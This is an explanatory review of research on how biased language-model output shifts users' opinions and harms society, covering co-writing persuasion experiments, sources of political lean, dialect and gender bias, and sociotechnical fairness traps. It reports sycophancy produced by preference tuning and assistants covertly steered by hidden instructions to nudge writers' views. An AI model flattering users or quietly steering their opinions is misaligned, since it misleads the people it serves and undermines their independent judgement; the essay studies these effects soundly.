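# How biased language model output affects readers' opinions and behaviour, and when its deployment harms society

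## What counts as biased output, and the two levels at which it can do harm

Language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and tools that draft messages, summarise news or rank job applications. Biased output is text from such a model that systematically favours one view, group or conclusion over others. Output can be biased in this sense without being unfair. Biased output raises concerns at two levels. It may change the opinions of the people who read it or write with it, and its wide deployment may entrench prejudice and shift opinion across a whole society.

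A writing assistant on a social network is a small example. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave language models real posts to improve and told them to keep the user's voice and meaning. One post, tagged #feminist, said that "trying to make this world a better place for everyone makes me ugly". A small model from Meta returned "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive", plus a line about being a vocal advocate for equality. The post's score rose from 0.70 to 0.97 on the researchers' automatic scale, which runs from 0 (against feminism) to 1 (in favour). Some edits reversed the writer's position. A post mocking climate change as a hoax, for example, came back with the tag #ClimateAction. Most writers would notice that change, but the feminist edit is easier to accept, and followers would then read a firmer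 endorsement than the writer composed. LinkedIn, the professional network, offered a button of this kind for more than two years before withdrawing it. If one model edits posts for millions of people and tilts most of them the same way, the conversation on a topic may shift even though no single edit looks like propaganda.

### Statistical bias, social bias and lean

In statistics, bias is the gap between a model's prediction and the truth. More loosely, the word covers any built-in expectation, and some of these expectations are helpful. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "a large mouse climbed over a small elephant". Readers picture the right sizes only because they have prior expectations about mice and elephants, and the same expectations help a model.

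Social bias is a skew that disadvantages people because of traits such as race, gender, age or dialect. A model can be statistically accurate and still socially biased, which is why *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between accuracy and social bias. If a firm has mostly hired men, a model that correctly predicts whom the firm would hire will rate women lower. Representational harm comes from how a text portrays a group, for example when it repeats a stereotype. Allocative harm occurs when a decision unfairly denies a group opportunities or services, such as jobs, loans or medical care.

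A model's lean is the direction its output tilts on a contested question, such as abortion or the minimum wage. Lean is a newer research subject than gender bias. Among the pre-2024 papers that Gupta and colleagues surveyed, 114 dealt with gender bias and six with political bias. Lean is also harder to define, because people don't agree on what a neutral answer to a contested question would be.

### Why political neutrality has no agreed definition

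Political scientists tend to avoid the phrase "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue that bias is ill-defined if neutrality is. They instead placed models on the same scales as American politicians, judges and voters. Most models looked moderate on the main partisan dimension when compared with members of Congress, but every model fell on the Democratic side when compared with voters.

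Philosophers doubted that full neutrality was possible before chatbots existed. John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure (the rules rest on no contested values), of aim (nobody intends to favour a side) and of effect (no side in fact gains). *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts his view that the three cannot all be achieved together, and that neutrality of effect is impossible. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to chatbots. The midpoint between left and right is a moderate position, which is itself political, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a factual answer can favour a side. For example, a chatbot that answers a question about how much to spend on schools by stating the current share of the budget may seem to endorse that share.

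Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so developers can still try to approach it, and they compare ways of doing so. A model that refuses political questions favours nobody in its answer but doesn't help the user. A model that sets out every reasonable view helps more, but may make weak claims seem more credible than they are.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the US budget director (Vought, 2025), requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. These requirements mostly concern what developers intend. A model that unintentionally acquired a partisan lean from its training text could satisfy the rule on intent and still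 fail a test of its effects.

A claim that a model is biased needs a stated reference point, such as the median voter. When a model edits a user's text, the reference point is unusually clear because it is the user's own draft.

### How a lean gets into the output

Developers first train a "base" model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the text used to train three openly documented model families. Only about 5 per cent of the documents from this first stage took a political side. In all the datasets they examined, including those for later training, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the balance of stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own stances (0.88,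 where 1 is a perfect correlation). A correlation across eight issues cannot establish cause, but it is what one would expect if models absorb the views in their training text.

Developers then tune the base model on example answers and human preferences to turn it into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues think most of the political lean enters at this stage. They put US survey questions to the base and tuned versions of three model families. On the 2022 questions, two of the base models scored near the centre and the third somewhat to the left. All three tuned versions scored around −2.75, on a scale where the average strong Democrat scores −3.06. Ceron and colleagues, however, found that most base models' stances already matched the training data. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the studies used different model versions, and one used American questions while the other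 used European voting-advice questionnaires. The tuning data were also the most lopsided documents in Ceron's sample. Both stages probably contribute, in proportions that vary from model to model.

A model's answers also depend on whose preferences it is tuned on. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tuned identical copies of a model on simulated feedback, one from a 90 per cent Democratic audience and the other from a 90 per cent Republican one. They asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. Depending on the model family, the copies chose different answers on 12 to 41 per cent of the questions, and in every run the average difference was in the expected political direction. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, far more extreme than anything the researchers claim about today's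 users. In a smaller trial, drawing both copies' feedback from the general population cut the disagreement from 32 to 4 per cent, so the company's choice of whose feedback to use has a large effect.

Feedback can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this happens. During tuning, a scoring system fitted to human preferences rewards the model's answers. If answers that affirm the user's stated belief earn a higher average reward than other answers, further training pushes the model towards agreement, whether or not the belief is true. The direction of the bias then depends on the user's views. Personalisation, in which a system changes its answers according to what it remembers or infers about someone, has a similar result. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback labelled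 by party, one gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of the test questions, while another barely distinguished between them.

The last source of bias is the product around the model. Companies usually prepend a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that asks its model Grok for background on a post. X publishes the instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could rerun them on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's background claims were about 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one. The researchers then removed the guidelines one at a time. The asymmetry depended on a single line, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary"; without it, the difference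 was no longer statistically significant. The test covered one topic and a small set of posts, but it shows that a sentence that never mentions abortion can tilt what readers learn about it. A company can change such a sentence without retraining the model.

The direction of a model's bias can also depend on the task. When asked for a statement about atheism, the models in the editing experiment wrote favourably of it, but their edits tended to shift users' posts against it, so a questionnaire would have wrongly predicted the direction of bias in their edits.

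### From one reader to a society

At the individual level, the harm is a change in a person: a reader comes to hold a different opinion, and perhaps later votes, buys or treats someone differently because of it. At the societal level, models repeat a prejudice to a great many people, decisions that rest on their output misallocate goods, or collective opinion moves. For a lean to do harm by way of people's opinions, several things have to be true at once:

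1. The output leans.
2. It reaches people. A tilt that shows up on a political questionnaire may never surface in what users actually ask.
3. It moves them.
4. The shift lasts, or leads to an act before it fades.
5. The effects add up across many people, or fall on people who cannot contest them.

Evidence for one link is weak evidence for the next. A strong bias has no effect if nobody asks about the subject, and a persuasive answer has no lasting effect if the reader forgets it within days. But a small shift could matter if a single model pushes many people the same way, whereas the slants of rival newspapers partly cancel out.

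Social bias can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. If a model that ranks job applications marks down women, they are harmed when they are rejected, and they may never learn that a model was involved. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) notes that such systems can harm groups who never use them, and that they can also serve people poorly when their way of speaking or writing is scarce in the training text. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), tuning limits bias when someone prompts a model with an open stereotype, but the bias often resurfaces in less familiar tasks such as writing reference letters and screening CVs. These direct harms don't depend on the third and fourth links, so experiments on persuasion cannot settle how serious they are.

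### How experiments test the claim

Where harm does depend on changing minds, researchers can test directly whether biased output changes opinions. They assign people at random to use a biased model or to join a control group, which uses a different model or none, and then measure everyone's opinions. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in what they read, so a gap in opinion larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to argue one side.

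That assistant was a steered model, meaning that someone had instructed it to favour a side, usually without the user's knowledge. An unsteered model is used as supplied, without such an instruction, though it may still lean for the reasons above. Experiments with steered models test what a company or government could do on purpose, while experiments with unsteered models test the effects of ordinary use. Aldahoul and colleagues ran both. Across all conversations, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but the steered conversations accounted for the whole effect. The Grok case doesn't fit neatly into either category, because X's instruction named no side but still produced a tilt.

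To compare studies that use different questionnaires, researchers convert results to an effect size, *d*: the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of individual answers). Suppose people rate a policy from 1 to 7. The control group averages 4.0, the group that used a steered model averages 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then

*d* = (4.3 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.2,

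which by convention is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the second group now stands above about 58 per cent of the control group. The figure does not reveal whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot. It also depends on the comparison. Had the study set a group steered in favour against a group steered equally hard the other way, the same persuasive force would have given a *d* of 0.4.

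Sample size matters as much. With 100 people in each group, an estimate of 0.2 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.08 to 0.48, which includes no effect. With 1,000 in each, the interval narrows to between 0.11 and 0.29. A small study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Aldahoul and colleagues' null result for unsteered models is stronger, because their interval excluded the smallest effect they had registered in advance as important.

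### Three views of how serious it is

Researchers who follow Jakesch and colleagues worry about latent persuasion, in which a model changes people's opinions without their noticing by producing some views more often than others. In the sociotechnical view, harm arises from a model together with its users, its institution and its purpose, so even a modest skew can become serious once employers, hospitals or platforms rely on it. Sceptics answer that chatbots change few minds when nobody has steered them towards particular opinions, and that the danger to opinion comes mainly from people who choose to steer them.

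## The case that biased text changes readers' minds without their noticing

Readers can usually tell that a campaigner's leaflet is meant to persuade them. Latent persuasion, as Jakesch and colleagues describe it, requires only that a model's output favour some views over others, whether or not anyone planned it. Someone who asks a writing assistant to help finish a sentence then gets a suggestion that also expresses an opinion.

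Latent persuasion extends research on nudges. A nudge makes one choice more convenient than the others, for example by enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. A writing assistant can nudge opinions by making some views easier to put into words. Its bias is harder to spot than the default option on a form, because a handful of suggestions reveals little about the model's overall slant. Even the model's developers may not know about the bias, and it may vary between products or between users of the same product. Latent persuasion also reaches the people who read what the user posts.

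Most experiments on latent persuasion use writing assistants, so participants read the model's suggestions while writing their own text.

### The 2023 experiment on social media

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults whether social media is good for society. The question appeared on a mock page from the discussion site Reddit, and participants had to reply in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and favoured social media for about half of them and criticised it for the others. Whenever a participant paused, a suggested continuation appeared in grey about a second and a half later, letter by letter, as if a partner were typing. Participants could accept it word by word, ask for another or carry on typing.

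The researchers steered the model with a hidden instruction, placed before the participant's text, to explain why social media is good or why it is bad. This was not enough, because GPT-3 tended to continue in the same direction when a participant argued strongly for one side. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86 per cent of the complete sentences that the model suggested took the intended side.

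A separate group of 500 people then judged which side each sentence in the posts took. In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 per cent that it is bad. The odds of a sentence arguing that social media is good were 2.04 times as high with the favourable assistant as in the control group, and the odds of a sentence arguing that it is bad were 2.0 times as high with the critical assistant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 2.04 raises a share of 28 per cent to about 44 per cent.

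Some of that difference comes from the assistant's own text. Paid participants have a reason to hurry, and accepting suggestions is a quick way to write five sentences. But on average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and about 25 per cent jointly with the assistant, and accepted 11.5 per cent whole. About a quarter of participants used none of its suggestions. The fastest writers showed the largest effect. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38. Among people who took four to six minutes, the gap was 0.20 (*d* = 0.34). Convenience therefore explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. Participants chose their own pace, so the quick and slow writers may also have differed in other ways.

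After writing their posts, participants took a survey without the assistant, which is better evidence of their own opinions than the posts are. In the control group, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant (equivalent to *d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). These effects are small, but they followed a single task that took six minutes on average.

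Few participants objected to the assistant. Even among those who disagreed with it, only 15 per cent said that it lacked knowledge or expertise. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with it said that its suggestions were not "reasonable and balanced". Among those who disagreed, 30 per cent said this, but more than half found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. About a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who disagreed, thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

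The figures on awareness are less reliable than the main result. A person who noticed the slant but found the arguments sensible could easily have called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers also didn't measure people's opinions before the writing task, because they worried that asking in advance would commit participants to a position. They asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, but the assistant had affected those answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. The researchers probably counted some people whom the assistant had won over as people who had agreed with it all along, which would blur the contrast between 10 and 30 per cent. The survey result does not have this problem, because it compares randomly assigned groups and so doesn't depend on a record of prior opinions.

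### Five political issues and a measure of earlier opinions

Jakesch and colleagues had chosen a subject on which many people are undecided, so the effect might not hold for more divisive ones. They soon repeated the experiment with a different topic, and AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that the assistants swayed participants again. A larger test followed in March 2026, when *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in all.

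In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had steered to support testing. Afterwards everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated subjects to disguise the study's purpose.

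Participants who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Half a point is half the distance between "not sure" and the mildest position on either side. Comparing this with the 2023 result requires the standard deviation of the answers. If it were 1.2 points, for example, half a point would be a *d* of about 0.4, roughly twice the earlier effect.

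The second experiment added the measure of prior opinion that the first lacked. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before the writing task, then assigned each to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal position on some topics and a conservative one on others. For example, a participant who typed "In my view" when writing about the death penalty might see a continuation arguing that it should be abolished because executions violate the US constitution's ban on cruel punishment.

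If researchers measure opinions only after the task, a gap between two groups could in principle arise because the control group moved. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, consider this unlikely but point out that many older studies of attitude change could not exclude it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues could exclude it because they also measured opinions beforehand. The people who used the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, and the control group did not shift.

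The 2023 and 2026 experiments come from overlapping teams, so it is useful to have at least one result from elsewhere. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) found that participants judged a female job candidate more competent after an autocomplete tool had suggested stereotypically male traits for their evaluations of her.

### Suggestions compared with a list of the same arguments

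Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the assistant changed people's minds simply by showing them some good arguments, as a newspaper column might. In the experiment on standardised testing, another group read a fixed list of arguments from the model before they started, then wrote without the assistant. The interactive suggestions shifted opinion more than the list did.

A preprint of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributed part of the influence to people incorporating biased viewpoints into their own writing. The published version is more cautious, concluding only that access to the biased information does not fully explain the influence. The caution is justified, because reading a list in advance differs from receiving live suggestions in more than one way. Participants could have skimmed the list, or forgotten much of it by the time they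 needed an argument. The suggestions kept coming, and each continued a sentence that the participant had already begun. The comparison is good evidence that the form of delivery matters, but it doesn't show which feature of the delivery made the difference.

About 30 per cent of those who used the assistant in this experiment accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Nobody assigned these people to refuse, so they may already have differed from the others. That difference probably made a shift harder to detect, though. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the people who refused would have started further from its position than the average participant.

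### How a suggestion could change a writer's mind

Jakesch and colleagues considered three explanations. The simplest is that the assistant's suggestions gave writers new information, such as a benefit or drawback they had not thought of. They doubted that this fully explained the effect, because posts written with the assistant favoured its position from the first sentence. If its arguments had been persuading people, they would have expected a gradual change, as earlier researchers had observed with human co-writers. This is fairly weak evidence, because one good argument in the first suggestion could produce the same pattern, and the study measured what people wrote here, which may differ from what they believed. The list of arguments in the 2026 experiment is a better test, and it is also evidence against new information as a complete explanation.

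Social pressure is another possible explanation, but it has the least support of the three. People often adjust their views to meet others' expectations, and some treat computers as social partners. The high ratings for expertise would fit this explanation. But the researchers had presented the assistant as a tool with no name or personality, and they found no sign in participants' comments that people felt obliged to go along with it.

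The remaining explanation draws on the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm opinions work out what they think partly by observing their own behaviour. Someone who has just written three sentences in praise of social media may conclude that they like it. Jakesch and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation, and note that the assistant strongly influenced participants who accepted many suggestions. That correlation proves little by itself, since people who already agree with a suggestion are also more likely to accept it.

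In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the act of writing. They gave 19 people a similar task with a steered assistant, then immediately replayed each session with the participant, pausing to ask what they had been thinking. Participants tended to begin with their own ideas, such as friends they had made during the pandemic. When a suggestion appeared, they would stop to read it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one recalled. From then on, they mostly decided whether they agreed with the assistant, which took less effort than working out what they thought.

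Several people accepted sentences they would not have written themselves, because the sentences were well phrased and did not contradict anything they meant to say. They then adapted the text. One participant accepted a general claim about social media connecting people around the world, felt that it needed a reason, and added one from personal experience. Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote about. One participant, who disliked how positive the assistant's suggestions were about social media, began arguing against them and so ended up writing about the subjects they raised.

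Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 1,291 of the sessions from 2023. Participants with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner than people who wrote alone. They seem to have spent part of the time they saved on typing reading the suggestions, which were on their screens for around 110 seconds. The researchers also simulated showing suggestions to the control group, based on how often those writers paused, and found that the suggestions would have been on screen for 72 seconds.

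The topics people wrote about also changed. The researchers sorted the text into 20 topics. One of these, addiction and distraction, made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of its users' finished text. If an assistant had suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the participant also wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high.

Some of this association could run in the other direction. The assistant continued whatever the participant had begun, so a person already writing about addiction would tend to receive suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between the two assistants is stronger causal evidence, because participants were assigned to them at random. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about making connections around the world, and people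 with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also think that the act of writing matters, but they see several ways it could change an opinion. One is self-perception, and another is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having said one thing while believing another, which people can relieve by changing the belief. A third possible explanation is biased scanning, in which people who have been composing arguments for one side recall those arguments more easily when asked for an opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

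Older research helps narrow the choice. In a standard test of dissonance, people write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds some of them that taking part is voluntary and instructs the others to write. According to dissonance theory, the reminder should increase the change in opinion, because people who chose freely cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Vaidis and colleagues ran this test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, but the reminder made no significant difference.

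That result counts against dissonance as the explanation. It also fits poorly with self-perception, because people who wrote something on instruction have little reason to infer their own views from it. Biased scanning does not depend on choice, and it fits the other findings well. It could explain why live suggestions had more effect than a list, since people work harder on an argument when they have to build it into their own text. It could also explain why people who accepted none of the suggested words still shifted, if the suggestions decided which arguments they spent their time on. So the data favour an explanation based on the act of writing, although perhaps not the one that Jakesch and colleagues had in mind. However, the essays in the dissonance test were about positions that people opposed, and nobody has yet run a co-writing experiment that tests these explanations against each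 other.

### What people notice

Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on all of this group's co-writing studies, told AIhub that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest why. Participants felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. One admitted drifting from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because they could always take the words back. Some also grew less careful over time. One read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing the accept key before reading to the end of the sentence.

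But some people noticed the slant. One interviewee found the suggestions suspiciously positive and decided not to use them. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, saw that the suggestions were negative, and accepted them anyway because they "weren't wrong".

Being aware of a model's slant is different from being aware of its effect. The evidence that people miss the slant is mixed. About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", but that wording, also used in 2023, is ambiguous. The evidence that people underestimate the effect is stronger. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments, but comparison with the control group showed that, on average, it had. Noticing the slant may not protect people much, since participants who had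 been warned about it shifted just as much.

### Demand effects, short delays and strong steering

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Participants who worked out that the assistant was supposed to change their minds might have reported a change that never happened. But only about 14 per cent of participants in the 2023 experiment thought the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Most believed the researchers wanted to know what people think about social media or how they use writing tools.

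Participants who do guess what the researchers expect may not act on it either. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five kinds of online survey experiment with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. Telling them did not change the results. Even paying people to answer as the researchers hoped did not reliably shift their answers in that direction. These experiments did not involve a writing assistant, but they make demand effects an unlikely explanation for shifts that appeared across two studies and several topics, in different political directions.

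The timing of the survey is a more serious limitation. In both studies, participants gave their opinions soon after they finished writing, when their arguments were still fresh in their minds. If biased scanning is the mechanism, the effect should be strongest then. In discussing the ethics of their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues described the shift as probably transient. Their results show that co-writing can change the opinion a person gives soon afterwards, but not whether the change would last a month.

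The most important objection for everyday use is that every model in these experiments was strongly steered. Jakesch and colleagues did this deliberately to find out what such models could do, and they accept that most products will have weaker and less consistent leans. When they gave GPT-3 an instruction only once, it tended to follow a participant who argued firmly for one side, and they had to repeat the instruction to keep it arguing against the participant. An ordinary autocomplete tool has no such instruction, so if a user already has a clear view, it may reinforce that view more than replace it. Bhat and colleagues also say that their strongest conclusions apply to assistants with opinionated suggestions.

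People who worry about latent persuasion have two replies. The first is that steering is a realistic threat in its own right. Jakesch and colleagues needed only a couple of hidden sentences to do it, and any company that runs a writing tool could add the same. Naaman called deliberate bias in AI products "a very plausible scenario" in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The Grok case showed that the hidden wording need not name a side.

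The other reply is that a single session may understate the influence of a weak lean. Participants in 2023 used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while people who have one in their email or word processor may see its suggestions every day. Some of what they write with it also ends up in the training data of later models, which could strengthen the lean. These concerns are reasonable, but the co-writing experiments do not test them. Repeated exposure might increase the effect, or users might learn to ignore the suggestions, as some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed were already trying to do. One of them, a trained writer, typed fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

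## The case that deployment turns biased output into harm across society

The co-writing experiments study individuals in a single writing session. Researchers who hold the sociotechnical view look instead at the employers, courts and hospitals that use a model. Biased output can do harm there without changing anyone's opinion, and if many employers rely on the same model, they may all reject the same people.

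### How prejudice gets into the text and back out again

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They began with who writes the web, and argued that a bigger dataset is not necessarily a more representative one. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that at most 15 per cent were women or girls. Filtering the text can make it even less representative. The makers of one large dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. This removed pornography, but it must also have removed pages where gay people used some of those words about themselves.

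Training then passes the prejudices on to the model, which may exaggerate them, as Weidinger and colleagues noted in their 2021 survey of risks. Suppose 60 per cent of the sentences about surgeons in the training text use "he". A program that always picks the model's most likely next word will write "he" every time.

Some of the resulting stereotypes are crude. In one test that Weidinger and colleagues describe, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases. Others can be seen only by comparing many outputs, such as when a model writes fantasy stories whose villains are never women, or uses passive verbs more often with women's names.

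People then publish what the model writes. Bender and colleagues expected some readers to feel demeaned by stereotypes of their own group, and others to absorb the stereotypes and go on to discriminate, perhaps without realising it. Some of the text also ends up in the training data of later models, which learn the prejudice again. Models can also preserve old attitudes. Movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people describe events, but a model trained on earlier text keeps using the old descriptions, a problem that Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Companies now release new models several times a year, which weakens this part of the argument.

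### Testing more than the model

If harm depends on how people use a model, a test of the model alone cannot measure it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed testing at three layers. They illustrated these with misinformation, but the layers also suit a tool that scores job applications:

- **Capability:** what the model produces. Does it score identical CVs differently when only the name changes?
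- **Human interaction:** what people do with the output. Do recruiters follow the scores, and do they follow them more readily for some applicants than for others?
- **Systemic impact:** what happens in the wider world. Who ends up with jobs once much of an industry uses the tool?

An October 2023 review of the available tests calls capability tests "critical, but insufficient", and points out that an effect too small to detect in individual users may become visible across a whole system. Most of the tests it found were capability tests, and few looked at users or society. It found 83 evaluations of representational harm, about one in six of which dealt with stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

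In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain why computer scientists often study only the model. Abstraction makes a complex problem manageable by hiding the details (de Troya, 2025), and Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that work on fair algorithms hides the wrong ones. In their view, fairness belongs to institutions such as courts and labour markets, so it makes no sense to call a piece of software fair on its own. They describe five "traps", or errors that come from treating fairness as a property of software.

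The framing trap is to assess a tool's fairness without considering the people who act on its output. Many American courts give judges a computer-generated score for the risk that a defendant will fail to return for trial. Suppose such a tool passes a test of equal treatment because it recommends release for 60 per cent of Black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants. If a judge follows every recommendation except a quarter of those to release Black defendants, 60 per cent of white defendants go home but only 45 per cent of Black defendants do. The court has then treated the two groups unequally, even though the tool passed the test.

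The ripple effect trap is the mistake of assuming that people will behave as before once a tool is introduced. A judge who is given a risk score may start to defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference by a private company. The score can also change a court's priorities. Punishment has several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only dangerousness, and judges who see it every day may give dangerousness more weight.

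The other three traps concern the design of the tool. Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold, for example from one court district to another. In the formalism trap, they assume that a mathematical definition covers everything fairness means. A well-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a risk score. Journalists showed that its error rates differed between racial groups, and its makers answered that it was equally accurate for both. Designers cannot determine by mathematics alone which of these matters more. They fall into the solutionism trap when they forget that it may be best not to build a tool.

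The harm a biased tool does depends on context, and may also be less than a test of its output suggests. Selbst and colleagues note, for example, that judges often disregard risk scores. Only observing the tool in use can show whether it makes matters better or worse.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Prejudice is especially hard for an institution to catch when a model does not state it openly. Linguists have long studied hidden prejudice in people by playing them recordings of two dialects and asking what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for 12 language models, the newest of which was GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave the models short texts that did not mention race, written in either African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") or standard American English ("I am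 so happy when I wake up"), and compared the models' predictions about the writers.

The traits that the models associated with texts in African American English were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans psychologists had recorded from people, including in a 1933 study. When the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly, the answers were much more favourable. Tuning on human feedback, which companies use partly to remove offensive output, had widened the gap between these answers and the associations with the texts. The models were also less likely to match writers of African American English with jobs that require a degree, such as professor or economist, and more likely to choose the death penalty for them in a hypothetical murder trial. Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against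 non-standard writing cannot explain it.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models newer than GPT-4: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. The study used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in both dialects, and had the models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated the tweets in the African American dialect less favourably, and the gap grew when the prompt included both tweets in a pair. Recruiters have to compare applicants to make a shortlist, so tests that present one text at a time may understate the bias in practice.

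The researchers then retrained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when they compared tweets directly.

These results have some limitations. The models rated the tweets, not the people who wrote them, so a low score for sophistication may partly reflect informal style, although a low score for intelligence is harder to explain this way. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the larger gap when the prompt left the dialect unnamed. All three main models date from 2024, so the newest systems may behave differently.

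However, the likely causes remain. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research which found that African American English made up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets. According to the paper, the scoring systems that companies use to tune models also tend to give the dialect lower scores.

### Stereotypes about age and gender

The accuracy of age stereotypes is unusually easy to check because official statistics record people's ages. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found no systematic difference in age between working men and women in the US census. In about 1.4 million online images and videos, however, women looked younger than men, and the difference was greatest for well-paid and prestigious occupations. Nine language models, most of them early ones, also associated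 women with youth.

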